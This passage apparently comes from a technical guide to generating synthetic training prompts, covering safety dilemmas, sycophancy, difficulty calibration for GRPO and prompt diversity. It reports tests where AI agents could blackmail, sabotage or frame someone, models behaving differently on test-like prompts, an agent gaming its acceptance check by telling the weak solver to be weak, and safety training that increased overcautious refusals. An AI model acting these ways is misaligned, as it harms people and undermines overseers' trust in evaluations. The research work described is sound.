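In one example, a security specialist at a power company asks whether to let automatic defences affect more of the grid without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, suggests quick automatic action only where the effects are small and reversible, and recommends leaving the decision to the company's staff.

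Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect with fictional tests in which an AI agent has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the chance in 22% of cases before this training and about 1% afterwards. Without step 4, which revises prompts that already pose a suitable dilemma, the rate after training was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. It was 19% without step 6, which revises the answers.

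### Flattery and false certainty

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and ordinary training can increase it. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that the instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM-8B repeated users' opinions 26% more often than the base model.

They addressed this with prompts in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the truth. A program turned labelled examples from 17 public language datasets into true or false claims, then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim. In one prompt, a 69-year-old linguistics professor disagrees that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and asks for the model's view. The model should agree with the claim whether or not the professor does.

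Wei and colleagues first asked each model about the claims without including a user's opinion, and removed the claims it got wrong. If a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the correct answers are effectively random to it, so it can't learn from them that a claim's truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. They trained each model on its own subset of the same 100,000 prompts, mixed with ordinary instruction data.

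One test used 2,500 false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The larger models rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user did. After training, they rejected nearly all of them in both cases. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to accept every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that many of its correct answers on the claims had been guesses, which would have made the filter useless. The effect of training was much smaller on questions of opinion with no right answer, where the models matched the user's view 5% to 10% less often.

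Irpan and colleagues took multiple-choice questions and wrote a second version of each in which the user prefers a wrong answer. They trained the target model to give the same answer to the second version as it had given to the original. This reduced sycophancy without lowering MMLU scores. Training on older answers from GPT-3.5 worked less well for every model except the smallest, for which the two methods tied on sycophancy. A variant matched the model's internal activations across the two versions instead of training on its answers. With this variant, Gemma 2 2B resisted the wrong suggestion on 64% of questions, up from 49%.

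The same two versions can supply a preference pair, with the answer given without the user's opinion as the chosen response and the answer given with it as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs worked very well for Gemma 2 2B but was the worst method for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Both studies tested the models only with users who were wrong, so a model that had learned to contradict people would have scored perfectly. The risk of teaching this seems greater in the second study, where the user was also wrong throughout the training data, while Wei and colleagues included users who were right. Training and test prompts both need to include users who are right and users who are wrong.

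Prompts that discourage false certainty can follow the same logic. A developer could pair "When did the Titanic sink?" with "What did the Titanic's chief baker eat for lunch the day before?" The model should answer the first plainly and admit that it doesn't know the answer to the second. If the set contained only unanswerable questions, the model might learn to express doubt about everything. The developer would also have to check what the target model knows, as Wei and colleagues did, because training a model to state facts it doesn't know could encourage it to guess.

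### Prompts that look like tests

Generated safety prompts often look artificial, and a model might recognise them and behave differently than it would with a real user. Good behaviour on such prompts would then be weak evidence of good behaviour in real use, and training on more of them might only teach the model how to act in tests.

Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give some support to this worry. The researchers think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in science fiction might. In a similar test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. The artificial setting seems to have made the behaviour worse rather than better, but the behaviour still depended on what kind of text the prompt resembled.

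One reply is to make the prompts more natural. Kutasov and colleagues asked Claude to look for these faults when it rewrote them:

- The user says "Hi there" or gives a name.
- The message is long and neatly organised, with more background than a real person would give.
- The system prompt begins with "You are", like most of the others.
- The system prompt mentions tools or information that the model can see it doesn't have.

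The last fault can ruin a prompt, because the model may use its answer to dispute the premise. But the evidence for the other repairs is weak, because leaving out the whole rewriting step made no clear difference. The published power-grid example, chosen at random, still has four tidy paragraphs and a lot of background.

Another approach is to train on prompts that differ from the test. Kutasov and colleagues compared training on dilemmas that users bring to Claude with training on scenarios much like the test, in which the AI itself faces the temptation.

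| Training prompts | Answers | Size in tokens | Harmful action in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests | Claude doesn't take the harmful action | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests | Claude also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| Scenarios like the tests | Claude also explains its values | 85 million | about 1% |
| Users' dilemmas | Advice rewritten to fit the constitution | 3 million | about 1% |

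The last two rows have the same score, but training on the users' dilemmas took about 1/28 as much data and gave the best result on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests lowered the test score without a matching improvement on that assessment. Such training is risky because it can hide a problem that remains elsewhere, so a developer who uses it needs a separate test that looks quite different from the training prompts.

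Varying the context around a prompt also seems to help. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed to ordinary chat prompts containing harmful requests, leaving the user's message unchanged. Reinforcement learning on a mix that included these prompts improved behaviour in the agent tests slightly faster than training on the plain chats alone. Many of Claude's earlier safety prompts had come from chats without tools, so the model had little training in applying its values as an agent.

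These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. The broader assessment is also artificial, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

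## Matching difficulty to the model being trained

A model may learn nothing from a prompt it always solves or never solves, even if the prompt is clear, correct and easy to grade. This happens mainly in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from differences between its own answers. Instruction tuning can still use a prompt the model never solves, because a teacher supplies the answer. For reinforcement learning, developers have to measure difficulty on the model being trained, since a prompt that suits one model may be useless for another.

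### When every answer gets the same score

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. The target model answers each prompt $G$ times, often eight, and a grader gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The numerator is the same signal as in the coat-price example, so a positive advantage makes an answer more probable. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is 2.47 and each wrong answer's is −0.35. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update.

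Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent. The chance that all eight agree is then $p^8+(1-p)^8$:

| Chance of solving the prompt | Chance that all eight attempts agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% |

Such prompts are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. On 51.4% of them, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so about half the computing used to generate answers would be wasted at the start of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on only such prompts, using 190 problems on which a model's 512 attempts all had the same result. Only GRPO's penalty for moving away from the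 reference model could still influence the training.

*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that the size of the expected update contains the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts the model solves. This factor is 0.5 when the model solves half its attempts and 0.22 when it solves one in 20. The other factor depends on how the right and wrong answers to that question differ. The paper presents this analysis only as a simplified intuition. It gives a good reason to avoid prompts the model almost always or almost never solves, but it doesn't prove that a 50% solve rate is the best target. Preference variance is a similar measure for preference pairs.

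### Autodata's loop

Evol-Instruct makes prompts harder without checking how the target model does on them. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, describe a system from Meta that tests each question on two models while it is still being written. They call the version in their experiments Agentic Self-Instruct. For questions about computer science papers, it works like this:

1. An orchestrator, the agent that runs the loop, sends a paper to the challenger. This model writes a question, some background, a reference answer and a weighted rubric.
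2. A quality check rejects the question if the background gives away the answer, if it tests only recall or if the rubric is faulty.
3. The weak solver, which is the target model, answers three times without seeing the paper. A judge scores the answers against the rubric.
4. If those scores are low enough, a much larger strong solver also answers three times.
5. The orchestrator accepts the question if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages below 0.5 and the gap is at least 0.20.
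6. Otherwise it tells the challenger which earlier questions were too easy, which defeated the strong solver and which failed the quality check. The challenger then writes an entirely new question from a different angle.

The strong solver helps separate hard questions from broken ones, since a question that a better model can answer is probably sound. Kimi-K2.6 was the orchestrator, challenger and judge, with Qwen3.5-4B as the weak solver and Qwen3.5-397B as the strong one. The agent's published instructions give looser limits than the paper's main text (0.65 for the weak solver and 0.60 for the strong one), so the exact rule is uncertain.

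Kulikov and colleagues compared the loop with CoT-Self-Instruct, which plans a question but never tests it on a solver. They ran the comparison in computer science and in law, using court opinions and other legal documents as sources for the law questions.

| | Computer science, plain | Computer science, loop | Law, plain | Law, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solver's average | 0.677 | 0.458 | 0.159 | 0.283 |
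| Strong solver's average | 0.696 | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.314 | 0.558 | 0.415 |
| Average rounds per accepted question | 1 | 6.59 | 1 | 4.98 |

In computer science, the plain questions were too easy. The challenger usually asked for a high-level summary first, which the weak solver handled almost as well as a model 100 times its size. In later attempts it asked about particular steps of an algorithm or the reasons for a result. Of the failed rounds, 80% produced a question that was too easy, and 13% produced one that the strong solver couldn't answer reliably. The loop accepted about 2,800 questions from more than 10,000 papers, and 1,300 of those passed a final check.

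In law, the plain questions were too hard. On many of them, the weak solver scored zero in four or five of its five attempts, which gives GRPO almost nothing to compare. The computer science rule would have accepted most of these questions because the gap was so large. Kulikov and colleagues replaced the fixed limits with a judge that reads all the attempts, decides whether the question suits GRPO and suggests a change, such as asking the solver to apply a ruling step by step instead of recalling it. The instructions forbid raising the weak solver's score by loosening the rubric. The gap narrowed, but the standard deviation of the weak solver's scores on the same question rose from 7.9 to 12.6 percentage points, which gave GRPO more to learn from.

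The gap in computer science is partly a result of the acceptance rule, which rejects any question with a gap below 0.20, so training results are better evidence. Kulikov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on equal numbers of plain and loop questions: 1,300 of each in computer science, 2,800 in law and 9,000 in scientific reasoning.

| Test | Before training | Plain questions | Loop questions |
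|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, held-out plain questions | 0.630 | 0.727 | 0.774 |
| Computer science, held-out loop questions | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| PRBench-Legal, graded by GPT-5 | 0.280 | 0.377 | 0.441 |
| PRBench-Legal, hard questions only | 0.167 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Principia benchmark (mathematics and physics) | 0.504 | 0.511 | 0.515 |

Training on the loop questions gave better results on every test, including the plain questions that the other model had trained on. But Kimi-K2.6 wrote the computer science questions, supplied the rewards and graded the test, so some of that gain may reflect its preferences. On PRBench, an outside legal benchmark with expert-written rubrics, GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.6 agreed on the ranking. The small model also scored higher than the untrained strong solver, which scored 0.404. Part of the advantage in law may come from format, because the loop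 shortened the questions from about 1,570 characters to 900, closer to the length of PRBench's questions.

The gain on the external Principia benchmark is small. Training on loop questions raised accuracy by 1.04 points and training on plain questions raised it by 0.67, though plain questions did slightly better with eight attempts per problem. Combining both sets doubled the amount of data but raised accuracy by only 0.74 points. Training also reduced the share of benchmark answers cut off by the 65,536-token limit from 17% to 2%, so it is a little surprising that accuracy rose by only one point.

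Kulikov and colleagues also automated improvements to the agent's instructions. One model read records of failed attempts and diagnosed the cause, another edited the instructions, and an edit was kept only if it raised the success rate on 25 held-out papers. Over 233 rounds of editing, the share of questions that separated the two solvers rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. The edits required questions to depend on the particular paper, kept the paper's solution out of the background, and removed rubric items with negative weights, which had lowered the strong solver's scores without improving the separation. The final figure is probably too high because it was measured on the same 25 papers used to select the edits. No model was trained on the resulting questions, so it isn't known whether they are more effective as training data.

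Optimising for a gap also encourages shortcuts. In some runs, an agent changed the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak. Some accepted questions depended on specific experimental numbers from a paper, which a model can't work out by reasoning. The gap between two models could therefore come from knowledge that isn't worth teaching.

### Cheaper ways to find useful prompts

Pass-rate filtering is the simplest alternative. The target model attempts every prompt several times, and the developer drops those it always or never solves. This needs no strong solver or rewriting, but a few attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. For example, if the model solves a prompt one time in 20, there is a 66% chance that it fails eight attempts in a row, and the filter will discard a prompt that could have been useful.

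A filter applied once also becomes outdated as the model improves. DAPO avoids this by generating several answers to each prompt during training, discarding any set that is all correct or all wrong, and continuing until the batch is full. This keeps the selection current but uses compute on answers that are discarded.

Koyluoglu tested a way to choose prompts before generating responses. A program sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right, and estimates how varied the rewards in each bin currently are. To pick each prompt, it draws a random value from every bin's estimate and takes a prompt from the bin with the highest draw. New results update the estimates. The estimates for unused bins grow more uncertain, so the program eventually tries those bins again.

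Training on randomly selected prompts raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 37.5% to 41.6%, while selecting prompts with the bins raised it to 42.9%. DAPO needed about 2.1 times as many answers to match the bins. Choosing prompts once before training gave half to two thirds of the bins' extra gain over random selection, so a single filter is a reasonable start for a small project.

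Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small second model to predict, from the text of a question alone, how varied the target model's rewards would be. The predictor works on questions the target model has never attempted, so it suits very large synthetic pools. On a set of over 3 million problems, choosing questions this way improved five models by 2.7 to 4.3 points over ordinary GRPO. Using a poor predictor can be worse than using none. A rival method that predicts the pass rate and picks questions near a target did worse than ordinary GRPO on four of the five models.

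The method that takes the least compute is to have a judge rate each prompt's difficulty without attempting it, as the Magpie developers did, but this rating doesn't take the target model into account. It may also be inaccurate. In the Autodata experiments, Kimi-K2.6 wrote questions that were far too easy in one field and far too hard in the other, and a model that misjudges difficulty when writing questions will probably misjudge it when rating them too. The judge in the legal loop had much better information because it read the solvers' answers. For open-ended prompts, developers can also measure how much rubric scores vary between answers. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) uses this variation to adapt prompts to the model.

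### Generators rewarded for difficulty

Developers can also train the generator to write problems at the edge of the solver's ability. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) uses one model both to write and to solve small programming tasks. The solver has to work out a program, its input or its output from the other two, and running the code reliably checks the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) trains two copies of a model in turn, one to write mathematics problems and one to solve them. It has no outside check, so it uses the solver's most common answer as the reference.

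The two generators earn different rewards:

$$R_{\text{Absolute Zero}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad R_{\text{R-Zero}}=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

Here $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that are correct, and $\hat p$ is the share that match the most common answer. In Absolute Zero, a task solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9, and one solved five times earns 0.5. In R-Zero, a problem earns the full reward of 1 when half the answers match the most common one, minus a penalty for repetition. The R-Zero solver trains only on problems where three to seven of ten answers match the most common one.

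Both methods worked at first. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's combined coding and mathematics score by 10.2 points, and R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score by about 6.5 points. The exact target seems to matter less than the theory suggests. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate, and final accuracy fell by 2%. They also found that the untrained model did as well as the trained one, or slightly better, when both had many attempts at each problem. Self-play appears to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

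R-Zero's weakness is that it relies on agreement among answers, which doesn't guarantee that they are correct. A problem on which only half the answers agree may be hard, but it may also be ambiguous or lack a condition. Over three rounds, the share of correct reference answers fell from 79% to 63%, as judged by GPT-4o. Performance later collapsed at every model size, though larger models took longer to reach that point. Wrong reference answers can't fully explain the collapse, because the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its reference answers were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% were.

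*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) traced much of the collapse to the problems themselves. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's difficulty filter made this worse, leaving only 27.6% valid, because broken problems tend to produce the moderate disagreement it selects for. To test whether invalid problems harmed training, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 problems that differed only in whether 507 invalid ones had been repaired. The model averaged 49.9% with the repaired set and 46.5% with the original.

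The generator also learned other ways to increase its reward. By the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of the training data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that R-Zero's problems became harder mainly because they got longer, not because they required deeper reasoning.

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reply "INVALID" to faulty problems. The generator then earns a positive reward only for problems that the solver accepts as valid in most of its replies and that don't repeat the type of another problem. After ten rounds, R-Zero had fallen to 34.6%, below the untrained model's 46.2%, while R-Quest reached 51.9%, its best score. Removing the validity check caused a late collapse, and removing the check for repeats caused a milder decline. R-Quest isn't entirely self-sufficient, because GPT-5.6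 Sol labelled the problems used to teach the solver to recognise faults. Other methods get reliable references from outside. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), SPICE takes both its questions and answers from documents.

### Whether harder prompts are better

The Autodata results in computer science and scientific reasoning seem to support harder prompts, since training on them also helped with easier questions. In law, the plain questions were harder for the target model, but training on them helped it less, which contradicts any general rule that harder prompts are better. The loop also changed the questions' style and quality, so none of the three comparisons isolates difficulty.

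Extremely hard prompts don't help GRPO. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes very hard prompts on which every answer stays wrong for many training steps in a row. Some newer algorithms learn from these prompts by penalising wrong answers, but they penalise nearly right answers about as much as the rest.

Fairly easy prompts can be useful because training on them strongly penalizes rare mistakes. If a model solves a problem in seven of eight attempts, the one wrong answer has an advantage of −2.47. *Beyond Variance* (2026) uses this signal by pairing a hard prompt that the model occasionally solves with an easy one that it occasionally fails. With one such pair per update, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 22.2% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition within eight attempts, compared with 16.8% when trained on two prompts chosen for the variance of their rewards. Koyluoglu's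 bins likewise increased the share of problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts, mostly problems of medium difficulty.

Choosing the hardest prompts for safety training can make a model overcautious. Gupta and colleagues found that a model trained on the hardest harmful prompts refused more harmless requests that looked harmful than a model trained on randomly chosen harmful prompts.

It is better to train on a range of prompts that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, with reference answers that a developer can trust, than on the hardest prompts possible. Trustworthy answers matter more as difficulty rises, because prompts with low pass rates are more likely to be faulty.

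### When to write new prompts

If a model solves a prompt 30% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will have the same result in about 6% of groups. Once training raises the solve rate to 95%, this happens in 66% of groups. This change can happen quickly. In Autodata, the trained model averaged 0.632 on held-out computer science questions from the loop, well above the 0.5 limit for accepting them, so the loop would now reject a typical question of this kind as too easy.

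Reselecting from the existing prompts may be enough for a while. Prompts that were too hard at first can become useful later, so developers should set them aside rather than delete them. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from uniform to mixed results during training. Prompts that the model has mastered are less likely to become useful again. POLARIS, an open training method, removes prompts with a pass rate above 90% at the end of each stage.

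New prompts become necessary when selection no longer finds enough mixed groups. A developer can detect this by recording the share of groups with identical rewards, separately for each task category, since a model may master school algebra well before it can write proofs. If most of those groups contain only correct answers, the generator should write harder prompts. If most contain only wrong answers, someone should check that the failed prompts are sound before the generator writes easier ones that build towards the same skill. The old pass rates don't apply to a larger or differently trained target model, so the developer should measure them again.

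## Keeping generated prompts varied

New prompts are useful only if they differ from those the model has already trained on. Asking a generator for the same thing a thousand times produces many similar prompts, because each call samples independently from the same distribution. If one idea has a 50% chance of appearing in each call, about 500 of the prompts will use it.

### Why generators repeat themselves

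Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the repetition to preference training. People who rate answers tend to favour familiar, predictable text, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They model the reward for an output $y$ as its true quality $q$ plus a bonus for being typical:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. DPO's formula for the best model then gives, for outputs of equal quality,

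$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, so outputs that were already common become more common. Suppose a generator writes probability problems about dice 60% of the time and about queues 40% of the time, and both kinds are equally good. With $\gamma=4$, the share of dice problems rises to 84% and the share of queue problems falls to 16%.

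Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Among 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they found that raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

They also had successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 continue poems, and scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between continuations. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO. The larger drop came before any preference training, so typicality bias in preference data can't be the whole explanation. But instruction tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), it can leave the output more varied than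 the data the model imitates, depending on the model and the dataset.

Different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. They couldn't determine the cause, but suggest that developers may share data sources or train on output from one another's models.

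*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures look worse than they are. Two answers to the same request typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 seems extreme only when compared with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the baseline pairs, so a smaller effect remains.

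When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Neither study compares the models with people, who have also called time a river for centuries. The lack of a comparison matters for claims about human creativity, but less for a developer who needs varied prompts.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, estimates how many completely different prompts a set is worth. For $n$ prompts, a program builds an $n \times n$ table $K$ that contains the similarity of each pair divided by $n$. Identical prompts have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones 0. The program then finds the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1 and show how much of the set lies along each independent direction. The score is

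$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

For three prompts, two identical and one unrelated, the table is

$$K=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The zero eigenvalue adds nothing to the sum in the formula, which is 0.6365 after the change of sign, so the score is $e^{0.6365}$, or about 1.89. The set counts as slightly fewer than two prompts because one of its two tasks appears twice as often as the other. Three identical prompts would score 1, and three unrelated prompts would score 3.

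If a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.8 replaces one of the duplicates, the score rises to about 2.35, although the set still contains only two tasks. The quality of the Vendi score therefore depends on the similarity measure. Most developers use embeddings, which reflect wording and subject matter, so the same geometry problem in two settings may count as two different problems.

### Prismatic Synthesis

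Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, a paper from NVIDIA, instead compare the changes that examples would make to a model's weights. They use the gradient of the training loss, scaled to length 1:

$$g(x,y)=\frac{-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert}$$

G-Vendi is the Vendi score of the training examples' gradients. If two examples have similar gradients, training on either one moves the weights in nearly the same direction, so the second adds little. The gradients come from a small model with 0.5 billion parameters, and before scoring, a random projection shortens each one to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the similarities between them.

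To see how the two diversity scores differ, Jung and colleagues generated two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems, one from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, the other from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. They trained models on samples of 10,000 problems from each set. On unfamiliar tests, the model trained on the set with many seeds reached 55% of a reference model's accuracy, while the one trained on the set with many personas reached 38%. The set with many personas had a higher embedding-based Vendi score (24.5 against 22.0) but a lower G-Vendi score (51.9 against 63.2).

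Prismatic Synthesis uses gradients to decide which new examples to keep:

1. A program computes a gradient for every example in the pool and sorts the examples into clusters, one for every 100 examples.
2. A generator reads five random examples from the pool and writes a new problem.
3. Another model solves the problem three times. The problem survives if at least two of the answers agree.
4. The program finds the cluster that the new example belongs to, and adds the example to the pool only if the cluster is among the smaller half.
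5. The process repeats with the larger pool.

The program discards whatever the generator writes too often, so the method doesn't depend on the generator producing varied problems when instructed to. The drawback is that many discarded problems already have solutions, because the gradient depends on the answer as well as the prompt.

Prismatic Synthesis started from 94,000 mathematics problems and produced about a million. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 75.3% on seven tests. DeepSeek's model of the same size averaged 72.8%, although its training data came from a 671-billion-parameter teacher and Jung and colleagues used one with 32 billion. The two datasets differ in many ways, so a comparison of generation methods is more informative. Data generated from examples alone, or with personas, stopped improving the trained model at around 50,000 to 100,000 problems, while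 data from Prismatic Synthesis kept improving it beyond 100,000. Personas gave an advantage only below 5,000 problems.

### Other ways to reduce repetition

Most developers use simpler remedies, which add variety in different ways:

| Remedy | How it adds variety | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Unlikely tokens become more common | Nonsense becomes more common too |
| Many prompts per call | Each prompt can differ from those above it in the list | Quality falls if the list is too long |
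| Verbalized sampling | The generator lists several prompts and gives a probability for each | Small models lose more quality |
| Showing earlier prompts | The request includes prompts to avoid | Calls have to wait for one another, and only some of a large set will fit |
| Base model as generator | Post-training hasn't narrowed its output | More faulty prompts |
| Several generators | Each model has its own habits | Many habits are shared |
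| Training for coverage | The generator learns to vary its output without a special request | Fewer correct outputs per attempt |

Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods on writing mathematics questions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 questions with each method, and Qwen3-32B answered them. The researchers then trained three small models on each set of questions and answers. The figures are averages over both generators, all three trained models and three mathematics tests.

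| How the generator wrote the questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training on generated questions | 32.8% |
| One per call | 30.6% |
| One at a time in a single conversation | 33.2% |
| Five per call | 34.3% |
| Five per call, with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five at a time in a conversation, with probabilities | 37.5% |

Training on questions from separate calls made the models worse on average. Asking for five questions in one call recovered more than half of the difference between the worst method and the best. Asking for probabilities, which defines verbalized sampling, added 1.8 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences to the typical reply to each request. The typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one very common joke, while a request for jokes with their probabilities typically gets a mix of common and rare ones.

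The evidence for adding probabilities is mixed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions that have many correct answers, with up to 100 answers per question. Adding probabilities to a plain request for all the answers lowered GPT-4o's coverage of the possible answers from 92.8% to 87.2% and raised Llama 8B's only from 92.4% to 93.8%.

The case for writing many prompts per call is stronger. In *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025) had GPT-4.1 nano write examples for training classifiers of software requirements. Their program already varied attributes such as format and industry, but asking for 20 examples per call instead of one still reduced the average similarity between examples by 22% to 28%. The trained classifiers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose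 by 6 to 44 points. They also searched automatically for the instructions that gave the most diverse examples. This reduced repeated wording on every task but didn't consistently improve the classifiers, so diversity is a poor target on its own.

### Temperature and training for coverage

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, September 2026) compared higher temperature with training on coding problems. It measured how much the structure of a model's working programs differed, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also measured coverage, which here means the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a problem is correct.

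On the HumanEval+ benchmark, raising Qwen3-4B's temperature from 0.8 to 2.6 increased structural diversity from 0.072 to 0.175 and coverage from 85.1% to 91.0%, but the output broke down near 3.0. At each step, a few sensible tokens have most of the probability, and a long tail contains the other sensible tokens mixed with nonsense. A higher temperature makes all the tokens in the tail more likely, including the nonsense.

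Their own method, DRY-SFT, has two steps:

1. The model writes five solutions to each problem. For each one after the first, it sees its earlier attempts and a request for a different solution.
2. The developers remove the earlier attempts and the request, then train the model on each solution as an answer to the problem alone.

At a temperature of 0.8, the trained model reached a structural diversity of 0.264 and a coverage of 96.0%. Training on five independently written solutions raised coverage by only 0.7 points, so the gain came from showing the earlier attempts. The solutions written in the first step had a higher structural diversity, 0.403. A developer who can make calls one after another may therefore get more variety by showing the generator earlier outputs than by training it.

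DRY-SFT slightly reduced the chance that a single attempt was correct, from 75.7% to 73.5%. On a set of data-science problems, the chance fell from 35.7% to 29.3%. Fithian and colleagues tested the method on writing solutions, not prompts. For a prompt generator, the equivalent effect would be a lower acceptance rate. If that rate fell by the same proportion as in data science, getting the same number of accepted prompts would require generating about 22% more raw prompts.

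Using a base model avoids the narrowing without extra training. *BARE* (2025) found that base models write more varied but lower-quality data than instruction-tuned models. Its method has a base model write drafts and an instruction-tuned model improve them. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on data from earlier generation methods.

Adding a second generator is easier, but the similarity between models that Jiang and colleagues found suggests a limited gain.

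### Different wording for the same task

A set of prompts can be worded in many ways and still cover few tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues asked their 15 models for metaphors again, this time telling each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Effective rank, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, rose from 44 to 120. But when a model labelled the idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance, although the most common idea did become less dominant.

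Varied wording is still useful, because it makes a model less sensitive to the way a user phrases a request. Nathawani reports in *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* that rewording the prompt changed the accuracy of early Nemotron checkpoints by up to 15 points. In one example, accuracy on the same questions was 82% with the instruction "Select the best answer", 78% with "Choose the correct option" and 74% with "Which of the following is true?". The model could solve the problems, but after an unfamiliar instruction it sometimes gave its answer in a format that the grader couldn't read.

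To add variety, NVIDIA keeps each problem and changes the instructions around it. Its developers combined five general instructions with ten answer formats, and a generator reworded the combinations. Judges rejected 15% to 20% of the results. Each format comes with a search pattern that finds the answer in a response, so the same prompts also work for reinforcement learning.

In the training data, 25% of the questions use one standard instruction and 75% use one of about 1,000 variants. Greco and colleagues reported halved variation with this mix when they tested Nemotron 3 Nano on science, general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Nathawani says that too many variants weaken performance on the standard format and too few leave the model sensitive to wording, but gives no results for other ratios.

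### Covering different kinds of task

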